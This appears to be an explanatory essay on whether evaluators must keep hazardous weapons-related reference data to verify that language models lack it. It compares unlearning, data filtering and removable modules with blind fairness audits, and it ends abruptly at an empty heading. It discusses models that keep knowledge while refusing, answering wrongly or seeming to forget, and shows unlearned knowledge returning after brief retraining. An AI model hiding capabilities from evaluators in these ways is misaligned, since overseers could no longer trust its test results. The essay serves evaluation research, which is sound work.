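# Must evaluators keep hazardous knowledge in order to verify that AI models lack it?

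## The question and the argument behind it

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep some knowledge out of them, especially knowledge of how to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An evaluator, who may be a person or group inside or outside the company, must then test the model and report whether the attempt worked. To do this, the evaluator seems to need the knowledge that the model should lack.

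For example, suppose someone who never studied chemistry marks a chemistry exam without an answer key. One pupil hands in a blank page, another fills the page with confident nonsense, and a third gets everything right. The examiner can pick out the blank page but cannot tell the nonsense from the correct answers. Even the blank page is weak evidence that the pupil knows no chemistry, since a pupil who does know it can also choose not to write.

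Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, ran a version of this examination on a harmless subject, perovskite solar cells. They took 755 questions whose answers they could compute from 45,441 records of experimental devices, collected 4,530 answers from six AI systems, and had other language models grade them. About one answer in five was correct. With the answer key, the strongest grader, Claude Opus 5.5, graded 99.4% of the answers accurately. Without the key, its accuracy fell to 84.9%, compared with almost 80% for a grader that marked every answer wrong. Giving it passages from the scientific literature instead of the key raised its accuracy only to 86.1%. Two smaller graders without the key accepted 45.7% and 58.0% of the wrong answers, and both gave first place to the one system that answered from memory without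 access to the literature, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

When evaluators want to confirm that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, the more serious grading error is rejecting correct answers, because it makes a knowledgeable model look ignorant. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of correct answers when it graded without the answer key. Accepting wrong answers causes a false alarm, since an ignorant model then appears to have the knowledge.

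### Knowledge, refusal and ignorance

A language model begins as a network of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pre-training, the main phase of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The model picks up facts without anyone entering them one at a time, because good prediction requires them. A model that correctly finishes the sentence "The capital of France is" has absorbed a piece of geography. According to *PretrainRL* (2026), this objective compels the model to learn grammar, meaning and facts together. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a small model every 20,000 steps during training. The model acquired facts in the first interval and kept learning some and forgetting others until the end. How often a fact appeared in the training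 text did not alone determine whether the model learned it. A developer therefore cannot tell what a model knows from the training text alone.

*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) defines a model's knowledge as its capability to produce factual outputs for inputs about the real world. By this definition, a model trained to refuse a request may still know the answer, and it is ignorant only if it lacks the capability to produce that answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, named refusal training as developers' main safeguard and noted that adversaries can get around it. Adversaries who do so still could not extract knowledge that the model lacks.

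A refusal from ignorance and a refusal for safety can look the same from outside. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two inside six models. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests: one that a model should decline because it cannot know the answer, one that it should decline because answering would be harmful or improper, and an answerable version of each. Both kinds of refusal shifted the models' internal state in largely the same direction (a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 means identical), and the differences emerged mainly in the later layers. These differences are some internal trace of the reason for a refusal, but they are weak support for a test of ignorance, because the unanswerable requests mostly concerned invented people and things, the models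 were small, and nobody had removed real knowledge from them.

### Three ways to make a model ignorant

Unlearning changes a model after it has been trained. The developer assembles a forget set, the data whose effect the model should lose, and adjusts the parameters again. The method Li and colleagues proposed, for example, disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and holds that activity steady on harmless text. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as the ability to selectively forget or suppress knowledge. Much of the dispute about the technique is over whether it removes knowledge or only suppresses it.

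In data filtering, developers remove hazardous material from the training text before training the model. There is far too much text for people to read, so developers rely on keyword lists and small automatic classifiers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods discard harmless documents and miss some dangerous ones.

A newer approach trains the model on hazardous data but confines what it learns from them to parameters that the developer can delete. An early version appeared in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training computes, for every parameter, the correction that would have improved the last prediction. In the variant that Shilov and colleagues developed, text labeled hazardous corrects only a reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and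 colleagues (2026) built a single model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language. When a module is removed, the model behaves much like one that never saw the corresponding data, and a developer could still offer approved users the version that includes the module.

All these methods begin with someone collecting or labelling hazardous material, or material close to it. So during training, the developer usually has some of what a later test would need.

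### Hazardous knowledge and reference data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for dangerous knowledge. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This covers even a burglar learning when a house will be empty. Hazardous knowledge is the narrower class of information that would materially help someone cause grave harm, such as by making a weapon of mass casualties. Some of it is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, a specific item such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Some is an idea hazard, a general approach from which a capable person could work out the rest. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, the risk created by pointing to an especially potent possibility, even one already in print.

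Hazardous knowledge has no sharp boundary. Li and colleagues place general biology at the harmless end, expert virology in between and instructions for a weapon at the far end, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may combine harmless pieces into something harmful. Whether a model has a piece of knowledge is also a matter of degree. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, observes that a program that tries every possible string of characters will eventually produce a correct answer, though nobody would say it knows the answer, and suggests looking at how efficiently a system narrows the search. A claim that a model "lacks" some knowledge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which knowledge and how much effort the questioner may spend extracting it.

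Reference data are the questions and answers, texts, sequences or images that a test compares the model with, and they contain the knowledge in question. Usually, a grader receives a question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this setup formally. Other tests use no questions. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted unseen documents from the removed subject, before and after a little further training on it. Both the training and the measurement used documents from that subject. If the subject is dangerous, the test material can be dangerous too. Bricman notes that an ordinary public test on bioterrorism, with answers, would amount to a "compendium on a topic better left undiscussed". Leaving out the answers does not fully solve this, because specialists' questions show which points they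 consider decisive, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for keeping hazardous knowledge runs as follows.

1. A claim that a model lacks some knowledge is verified only by a check that would have come out differently if the model had it.
2. Such a check needs reference data containing that knowledge.
3. No substitute gives the same assurance.
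4. Therefore someone who evaluates must keep it.

Premise 1 is an old idea about evidence in general. The philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) holds in *Severe Testing* that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Some statisticians instead weigh evidence only by how probable the observed result is under each of two rival hypotheses, and deny that a test's error rates should count once the data are in. The disagreement matters little here, because if a clean result is as likely from a model that has the knowledge as from one that lacks it, the result favours neither hypothesis on either account. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses how far one result can move belief, and also concludes that a test's value lies in how much it helps tell the hypotheses apart.

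If a model reveals its hazardous knowledge in one answer out of a thousand, a test of a hundred independent questions will fail to detect it about 90% of the time. Kaur compared eight existing sets of tests with a standard calculated in a similar way and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Mayo also warns that evidence can strongly favour one hypothesis over a single rival while leaving other rivals untouched. A run of unhelpful answers favours "the model does not know" over "the model knows and tells", but it does not count against "the model knows and refuses" or "the model knows and answers wrongly". A check that satisfies premise 1 has to distinguish ignorance from all three, and an evaluator needs more than the right answers to do that.

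Why should such a check need reference data? Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a small mathematical model of a grader without an answer key. In their words, "to grade, one must first be able to answer": the grader works out its own solution and approves an answer that matches. Let *c* be the probability that the grader's own solution is right, and *k* the number of possible answers, with the grader's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. The grader then approves a correct answer with probability *c*, and a wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1), when it happens to make the same mistake. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

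½ × [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)].

With four options, a grader that is right 25% of the time scores 0.5, which is chance, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 0.8. The actual score is lower if the grader and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as models with similar training often do. In the experiments, graders did no better than chance on research mathematics, where their own competence was very low, but gave a usable signal on factual questions and graduate-level science. For premise 2, this means that a grader can do without an answer key only if it knows the answers itself.

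Chen and colleagues limit the claim by noting that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, for instance when wrong units reveal an error or outside evidence settles the matter. How far this weakens premise 2 depends on the subject. An evaluator can test a supposed software attack without an answer key by running it against an isolated machine, but testing a recipe for a biological weapon the same way would mean trying to make the weapon.

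The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because premise 2 covers only direct checks and an evaluator might check indirectly. The evaluator could ask about safer, related subjects, use training data records to show what the model never read, or use cryptography to compare the model's answers with answers that nobody present can read. Each method gives some assurance, and the question is whether it gives as much as a direct test. Fairness research faced a related problem when auditors had to look for racial discrimination without data on race.

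The conclusion also goes slightly further than the premises, which concern only what a test needs on the day it takes place, whereas "keep" implies a length of time. The usual argument for keeping the knowledge is that developers release new models several times a year and the same question arises for each. The conclusion applies only to those who want to claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. A developer can decline to make that claim and protect the model as if it had the knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have warned that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities. It also treats the worst behaviour found in testing as typically only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

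### What "must evaluators retain" can mean

The answer depends on whether the question is about every evaluator or at least one. If every evaluator must hold the reference data, then each company, government institute and outside tester needs its own copy, and each copy could be stolen. If at least one body must hold it, the others can rely on that body. Blinded drug trials already work this way, since patients and doctors do not know who received the placebo, but somebody keeps the list.

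The evaluator also doesn't have to be the person with the knowledge. Bricman's scheme separates experts who write the questions and answers, an auditor who assembles the test without ever seeing the answers in readable form, and third parties who take it. The experts still know the answers, so someone may have to keep the knowledge even if the evaluator doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, makes a related distinction between information from biological safety tests that is for the public, information that is only for trusted expert networks, and information that stays private.

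"Retain" may mean storing the data permanently, or it may mean having access to them while a test runs and keeping only the score afterward. Temporary access still requires a custodian who stores the data and decides who may use them, but it limits how many people can lose or misuse them.

Finally, the knowledge can be held in people's memories or in files. Much of it is in experts' memories, including the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates a virology test called VCT as substantially more informative than the WMDP questions, partly because it targets this tacit knowledge. A virologist who marks answers creates no new hazard, because they already had the knowledge. Files are easier to lock away or destroy than memories, but also much easier to copy.

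The knowledge can also be in another model. A grading model with an answer key only has to compare answers against it, so the danger lies mainly in the key. The reasoning of Chen and colleagues implies that a grading model without a key must be able to answer the questions itself, which gives the evaluator a second model to guard. The model of Roland and colleagues has removable modules, and with its virology module switched on, it could serve as a reference for how the same system behaves when it has the knowledge. An evaluator who wants that comparison for the next test cannot let the developer delete every copy of the module.

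## What fairness research found about auditing blind

Anti-discrimination law covers traits such as race and sex, which researchers call protected attributes. A lender that wants to treat applicants of every race alike can make blind decisions, meaning it decides without information about race. The idea that this makes outcomes fair is called fairness through unawareness. An auditor who later examines the lender's decisions without knowing any applicant's race performs a blind audit. The audit measures the lender's decisions rather than making them, and it fails for different reasons than a blind decision does.

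### Blind decisions and blind audits

A blind decision produces unequal outcomes when other facts about people correlate with their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender with 100 applicants from an advantaged group, A, and 100 from a disadvantaged group, B. Seventy members of group A and 30 of group B live in a neighbourhood where everyone has a high income. The other 30 members of group A and 70 of group B live in one where everyone has a low income. The lender approves every applicant with a high income and rejects the rest. It ignores race, yet it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

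This lender relies on a single correlated fact, but a statistical model with many inputs can combine several weak clues into a strong one. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues described this problem in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) as redundant encoding, where deleting the explicit record of a person's group membership changes little because other data also encode it.

United States law has two theories of discrimination that correspond to this. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) summarises disparate treatment as intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact as harming one group more than another, even through a neutral policy. A race-blind system may well avoid the first and still cause the second. A gap of 40 points may or may not be acceptable, since a lender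 has reasons to care about income. The paper leaves that question to the law and ethics of each case, but points out that somebody has to measure the gap before anyone can judge it.

A blind audit fails at exactly this step. The gap, which researchers call demographic disparity, is

*δ* = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B),

and race appears in both terms. Without it, the lender's records show only that 100 of 200 applicants received loans. The records would look the same if group A had received all 100 loans, if group B had, or if each group had received 50. They are compatible with a gap of +100 points, −100 points or zero. This is a verification blind spot, a failure that a check cannot reveal because the data needed to see it are missing. It also violates the first premise of the argument for keeping hazardous knowledge, because the check would come out the same whether or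 not the lender's decisions favoured one group.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) offers some evidence that blindness to demographic data does much less harm in building a system than in auditing it. Using US survey data on income, employment, health coverage and mobility, Tomar simulated audits that compare several methods of making a model fairer and recommend one. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods but kept every label for the evaluation. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a new seed also drew a different sample of people. Still, missing labels disturbed the recommendation no more than ordinary noise did, and Tomar could establish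 this only because the evaluation used every label.

### Guessing race from an address

Auditors who lack data on race often estimate it. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname and address with census figures:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(address | race).

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. It outputs a set of probabilities for each person, and the auditor then has to decide how to use them.

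The usual procedure sets a threshold *q* of at least one half. The auditor counts a person as a member of a group if the probability exceeds *q*, and drops anyone who reaches the threshold for no group. The thresholded estimate of a group's approval rate is

(approved applicants counted as members) ÷ (all applicants counted as members).

In the example, the auditor knows each applicant's neighbourhood and that the richer one is 70% group A and 30% group B, with the proportions reversed in the poorer one. Using a threshold of one half, the auditor counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B. The lender approved every applicant from the richer neighbourhood and none from the poorer one, so the estimated gap is 100 points when the true gap is 40. The errors all widen the estimated gap, because the auditor has counted 30 successful applicants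 from group B as group A and 30 unsuccessful applicants from group A as group B.

Chen and colleagues then consider a second lender with the same applicants. This lender also prefers high incomes, but it gives group B a ten-point advantage within each neighbourhood.

| | Group A, richer area | Group B, richer area | Group A, poorer area | Group B, poorer area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
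| Loans from the first lender | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans from the second lender | 49 | 24 | 6 | 21 |

The second lender approves 55 members of group A and 45 of group B, a true gap of 10 points. The auditor sees 73 approvals in the richer neighbourhood and 27 in the poorer one, and reports a gap of 46 points. The auditor has again counted the 30 group B applicants from the richer area as group A, and because they were approved at a higher rate than their neighbours, they raise group A's apparent approval rate.

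The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose assigns nobody to a group. Each applicant counts fractionally towards both, in proportion to the probabilities. If *p* is an applicant's probability of belonging to a group and *Y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the weighted estimate of that group's approval rate is

∑ *pY* ÷ ∑ *p*,

with both sums running over all applicants. For the first lender, group A receives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 approvals out of 100 and group B receives 30, so the estimated gap is 40 points, which is correct. For the second lender, group A receives 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2 approvals and group B 40.8. The estimated gap is 18.4 points, much closer than 46 but still nearly double the truth.

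The weighted estimate worked for the first lender because that lender treated neighbours alike. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unbiased in large samples if the outcome is independent of race among people with the same value of the proxy, which here means the same neighbourhood. In general, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is

−E[Cov(membership, *Y* | proxy)] ÷ P(membership).

The covariance is positive when members of the group do better than their neighbours and negative when they do worse. Under the second lender's policy, the covariance for group A is −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Since group A makes up half of the applicants, its estimate is 4.2 points too high, and group B's is 4.2 points too low.

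This condition rules out the discrimination that many audits are meant to find. Suppose the second lender instead favoured group A by ten points in each neighbourhood, approving 80% of group A and 70% of group B in one, and 30% and 20% in the other. The true gap would be 30 points, but the weighted estimate would be 21.6. The estimate therefore understates the gap when a lender treats members of one group worse than their neighbours from the other group.

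Chen and colleagues also tried both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial make-up of each census tract as the proxy. The thresholded estimates overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted ones understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants not assigned to any group from 6.5% to 63%. The thresholded estimate was closer to the truth at lower thresholds, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to two errors that offset each other by chance, and they advise against relying on it. They could compare the estimates with the truth only because US law lets mortgage lenders record race. The same comparison would have been impossible with lenders' ordinary records for credit cards and car loans, where auditors most need the proxy.

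### What neighbourhood totals leave open

Kallus and colleagues prove that no formula can recover the second lender's gap from the same data. Their auditor has two datasets that share a proxy such as neighbourhood. The first contains decisions but no race, and the second, perhaps a census, contains race but no decisions. If some neighbourhoods contain both groups and both outcomes, at least two assignments of loans to groups fit both datasets but yield different gaps. More data of the same kind does not help, because the auditor would still never see race and the decision for the same applicant.

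What the auditor can do is work out every gap that the data allow, an approach called partial identification. For each neighbourhood, the share of applicants who both belong to group A and receive a loan must lie between

max(0, *share of A* + *share approved* − 1) and min(*share of A*, *share approved*).

The second lender made 73 loans in the richer neighbourhood, where 70 of the 100 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. Group A received at least 43 of those loans, because group B could have received no more than 30, and at most 70. In the poorer neighbourhood, group A has 30 members and could have received anywhere from none to all of the 27 loans. Group A therefore received between 43 and 97 of the lender's 100 loans, leaving between 57 and 3 for group B. The true gap could be anything from −14 to +94 points.

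So the auditor cannot tell which group the lender's decisions favoured. The true gap of 10, the weighted estimate of 18.4 and the thresholded estimate of 46 all lie inside the range, and the data don't show which is right. Both estimates are precise because they assume something about how the lender treats neighbours of different races, which is what the auditor set out to discover.

For the first lender, the same calculation gives a single answer. Everyone in the richer neighbourhood received a loan, so exactly 70 members of group A did, and the gap must be 40. Kallus and colleagues show that the range always narrows to a single value when the proxy fully determines either the decision or the protected attribute. This gives a blind audit one legitimate way to get an exact result. An auditor who sees every input to a fixed decision rule can predict each decision, and then needs only the share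 of each race among people with each combination of inputs. A census may give those shares by neighbourhood, but seldom by neighbourhood, income, savings and repayment history together.

A range can also be narrow without shrinking to a single value. In a second case study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Kallus and colleagues used genetic data as a proxy for race and got small ranges. The ranges were quite large in mortgage lending, where the proxies were location and income. Even a wide range proves that a disparity exists if it excludes zero.

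In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested how such ranges behave when the two datasets do not match perfectly. They simulated 1,000 populations, each with its own decision model, and gave the auditor 25 pairs of partial datasets for each population, 24 of them distorted. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 cases. The average of the possible gaps had a mean error of only 0.2 points across all the simulations, but the errors had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The errors mostly cancelled out across thousands of simulations, which does not help someone auditing a single bank. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation required grows exponentially as variables are added.

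### Group totals and small labelled samples

The best reply to this pessimism is that a fairness audit never needs to know the race of any particular person. By Bayes' rule,

P(approved | A) = P(A | approved) × P(approved) ÷ P(A).

The lender knows how many applicants it approved. For the second lender, 55 of the 100 successful applicants and 45 of the 100 unsuccessful ones belong to group A. Those two totals are enough to calculate approval rates of 55% for group A and 45% for everyone else, and so the exact gap. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) builds an auditing method on this fact. The method uses quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a trait is in a group without trying to classify each member correctly.

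These totals work where the neighbourhood totals failed because they count race and the decision together. To produce them, somebody must either have seen both facts about the same people or estimate the totals from other people for whom both are known. Fabris and colleagues use estimation. Their lender keeps race out of the data used to build the decision model and out of its real applicants' records, but has a small auxiliary sample of people whose race is known, perhaps from interviews or a voluntary survey. The auditor runs the decision model on this sample, trains one estimator on the people it approves and another on those it rejects, then applies each estimator to the corresponding group of real applicants.

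One of the estimators they test corrects a crude guess for its known error rates. Suppose the guess is once again that everyone in the richer neighbourhood belongs to group A. Among the second lender's successful applicants, the guess assigns 73% to group A. It is right about 49 of the 55 who do belong to that group (89.1%) and wrong about 24 of the 45 who do not (53.3%). The corrected share is

(0.730 − 0.533) ÷ (0.891 − 0.533) = 0.55,

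which is exact. The same correction gives 45% for the unsuccessful applicants. A guess that produced a gap of 46 points on its own now produces the true 10.

The estimate depends on the error rates of 89.1% and 53.3%, which an auditor can learn only from people whose race is known. Those rates must also be the same among the real applicants as in the sample. Fabris and colleagues note that several of their estimators are unbiased if the sample and the applicants differ in the size of each group but not in the kind of people within it. A survey that mostly attracts prosperous members of group B would break that condition. In the paper's experiments, quantification estimated gaps better than both the thresholded and the weighted methods under five kinds of mismatch. Two of the estimators measured gaps precisely but were poor at guessing any individual's race.

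The fairness research challenges a premise of the argument about hazardous knowledge, that no substitute gives the same assurance as a direct check. A substitute can give nearly the same assurance, but it has to be calibrated against a small amount of the information it replaces.

LinkedIn runs an audit of this general kind to check its ranking systems for racial disparities, although only about 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One team randomly alters some of the survey answers, so that nobody can be sure what any respondent said, and combines them with BISG probabilities. A second team holds the ranking scores and outcomes. The two teams match their encrypted records, the first calculates weighted sums on numbers it cannot read, and the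 second decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn then deletes all data on individual members.

The system shows that an evaluator can use sensitive data at large scale without seeing them or storing them in one place, but encryption doesn't make the guesses more accurate. LinkedIn's disparity measures use the same kind of weighting as Chen and colleagues', and Osoba and colleagues list the resulting bias among the method's known limitations. LinkedIn had first tried to correct the voluntary answers for self-selection. The corrected estimates usually had the right direction of disparity but were less reliable about its size.

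Outside auditors usually have access to less data than LinkedIn's own staff. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and one predicting health coverage. They gave the auditor summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Common privacy measures, such as trimming or anonymising the individual records, could greatly increase the auditor's errors in comparing groups, which is one of the simplest tasks an auditor performs. Zaccour and colleagues also warn that an organisation can appear cooperative while handing over data too poor to reveal a disparity.

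### How the law settled the conflict

For decades, as Chen and colleagues describe it, US credit card and car loan companies had to show that they did not discriminate by race, yet could not ask applicants their race, except through a voluntary question used only to check compliance. Regulators therefore estimated applicants' race for audits, while lenders could not use even estimated race in their decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, used BISG to estimate race in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The case became controversial partly because other researchers found that BISG tends to exaggerate disparities.

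In 2026 the CFPB removed much of the reason for such audits. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that a rule effective 21 July eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, traces the test to 1977 and its removal to a presidential order of April 2025. If only disparate treatment counts, a statistical gap between groups is no longer a violation in itself, and regulators have less need to know applicants' race.

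The new position may not last. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. States can also set their own rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders object to New Jersey's attempt because they argue that a lender answerable for a racial gap has to start considering race in its decisions, which federal law forbids. Their objection concerns the difference between a blind decision and a blind audit, since they doubt that a company can measure a gap by race, be liable for it, and still decide as if it did not know.

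The European Union permits the data but restricts their use. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows companies to process "special categories of personal data", such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The article has been in force since 27 July 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). It replaces an earlier permission that covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education.

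Under the text in the Official Journal, a provider may use the data only to the extent strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider must limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, replace names with pseudonyms, and restrict access to authorised people who owe a duty of confidentiality. No other party may receive or access the data. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and must record why other data would not have sufficed. Other providers, and organisations that use AI systems, may rely on the same permission if the possible bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, but the article explicitly creates no duty for them to look for bias.

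The threshold rose during the negotiations. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Commission had proposed that processing need only be "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament both insisted on strict necessity. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the stricter standard in January, according to the National Law Review.

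Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data in audits that need them, but it does not allow auditors to keep them. A provider must also consider substitutes first and explain why they fail. The results of Kallus and colleagues could supply that explanation, since they identify when a proxy leaves the size or even the direction of a gap undetermined. The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with independent auditing. Read literally, it confines the data to the company whose system is under suspicion, so an outside auditor who relied on this article alone would have to trust the company's figures.

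### From fairness audits to hazard tests

An evaluator checking whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge is in a similar position to a loan auditor, and most parts of each check have a counterpart in the other.

| Part of the check | Fairness audit | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer withholds | The protected attribute, from the decision | Hazardous knowledge, from the model |
| How it can come back | Income, address and other correlated facts | Harmless pieces that the model combines |
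| What a direct check needs | Each person's attribute beside the decision | Reference data beside the model's answers |
| An indirect check | Race guessed from surname and address | A proxy test on a safer, related subject |
| What calibrates the indirect check | A sample of people whose race is known | Models tested on both the safer and the dangerous subject |
| Whom a leak harms | The people in the records | The public |

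The two kinds of audit are most alike in how they calibrate proxies. Surname and address can predict race because a census once recorded all three, and the error rates of those predictions are calculated from people who stated their race. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a model on a safer subject needs some reason to believe that the score rises and falls with the dangerous knowledge, which someone who has measured both can supply. The fairness literature therefore suggests that at least one body needs the dangerous material, but gives little reason for every evaluator to have a copy.

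The definitions of the two checks alone give evaluators a reason to store reference data for hazard tests long term, and that reason is largely absent for fairness audits. A fairness audit needs an attribute for each person, or at least for each person in a sample, and next year's applicants are different people. Deleting the records after one audit therefore makes little difference to the next, which would need new records anyway. A hazard test needs one set of reference data, which can serve for every model that developers release. If evaluators had to delete it after each test, as Article 4a requires for personal data, someone would have to assemble the dangerous material again each time. It is also easier to have a single custodian for hazard data, since the amount of material need not grow with the number of models.

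Leaks of personal data and leaks of hazardous data harm different people. When a company's records of race or health leak, they harm the people they describe, and Osoba and colleagues observe that the audit was supposed to protect those people. The harm grows with the number of records and how long the company holds them. Some of those people can also weigh the risk for themselves, as LinkedIn's 6% did when they answered the survey. A leak of hazardous reference data endangers people who have no connection with the test and never agreed to it, and a single item may be enough. Limiting how many records an auditor holds therefore protects people well against leaks of personal data but may protect them poorly against leaks of hazardous data.

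Fairness is also a relation between variables, so an auditor can replace every name with a number and call the two groups "blue" and "green" without changing the size of the gap between them. That is why LinkedIn's teams can work with encrypted records and reveal only totals, and why an auditor with no individual records can still bound the gap using a census. A hazard test depends on content that can't be relabeled this way, because the grader has to compare what the model wrote with what is true. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a chip that run agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read, can hide the reference data from the evaluator, but the comparison still requires that data. There is also no census of what models know from which an evaluator could calculate the highest and lowest possible amounts of hazardous knowledge.

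Finally, a fairness auditor usually has a complete record of the lender's decisions and lacks only the attribute, so adding race to the second lender's file would show how large the gap is. But a hazard evaluator with perfect reference data may still be unable to determine what the model knows, because the model can withhold it.

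## Unlearning and the difference between removed and hidden knowledge

Unlearning makes hidden knowledge especially hard to detect, because the developer trains the model to do badly on the material an evaluator later uses to test it. A low score shows that this training changed the model's answers, but not that it removed the knowledge.

### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment about one fact, the founding year of the World Health Organization. The correct answer is 1948. Imagine a second world that differs only in that the answer is 1949, and suppose that a developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the year. If the unlearning removed the fact, nobody could work out from a model's parameters which world it came from. The parameters may still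 differ, since training involves chance, but they do not differ because of the answer. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer, *θ* the parameters after training and *U*(*θ*) the parameters after unlearning, removal means

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the parameters of a model that reliably knows the answer carry one bit about it. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. A model with a rough sense of history can infer that the organisation is not a million years old, whatever its developer made it unlearn.

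*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes suppression as blocking an output while leaving the knowledge potentially recoverable. In both worlds of the example, a suppressed model replies that it does not know the year. Its replies therefore carry no information about the answer, even though one bit remains in its parameters. A test based only on replies gives the same result for suppression as for removal.

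Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a model that answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Other researchers then trained the unlearned model on five examples from outside the forget set, and its score rose to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in the model after unlearning.

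Privacy research uses a different standard, exact unlearning, which requires the unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. This standard concerns the influence of particular data, whereas Deeb and Roger's definition concerns a fact. If two training documents both give the founding year and the forget set contains only one of them, a model retrained without that document satisfies exact unlearning but still learns the year from the other. That may be good enough for someone who wants a company to delete their records, but it isn't enough for hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records from which the model learned the same thing.

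### Asking the model questions

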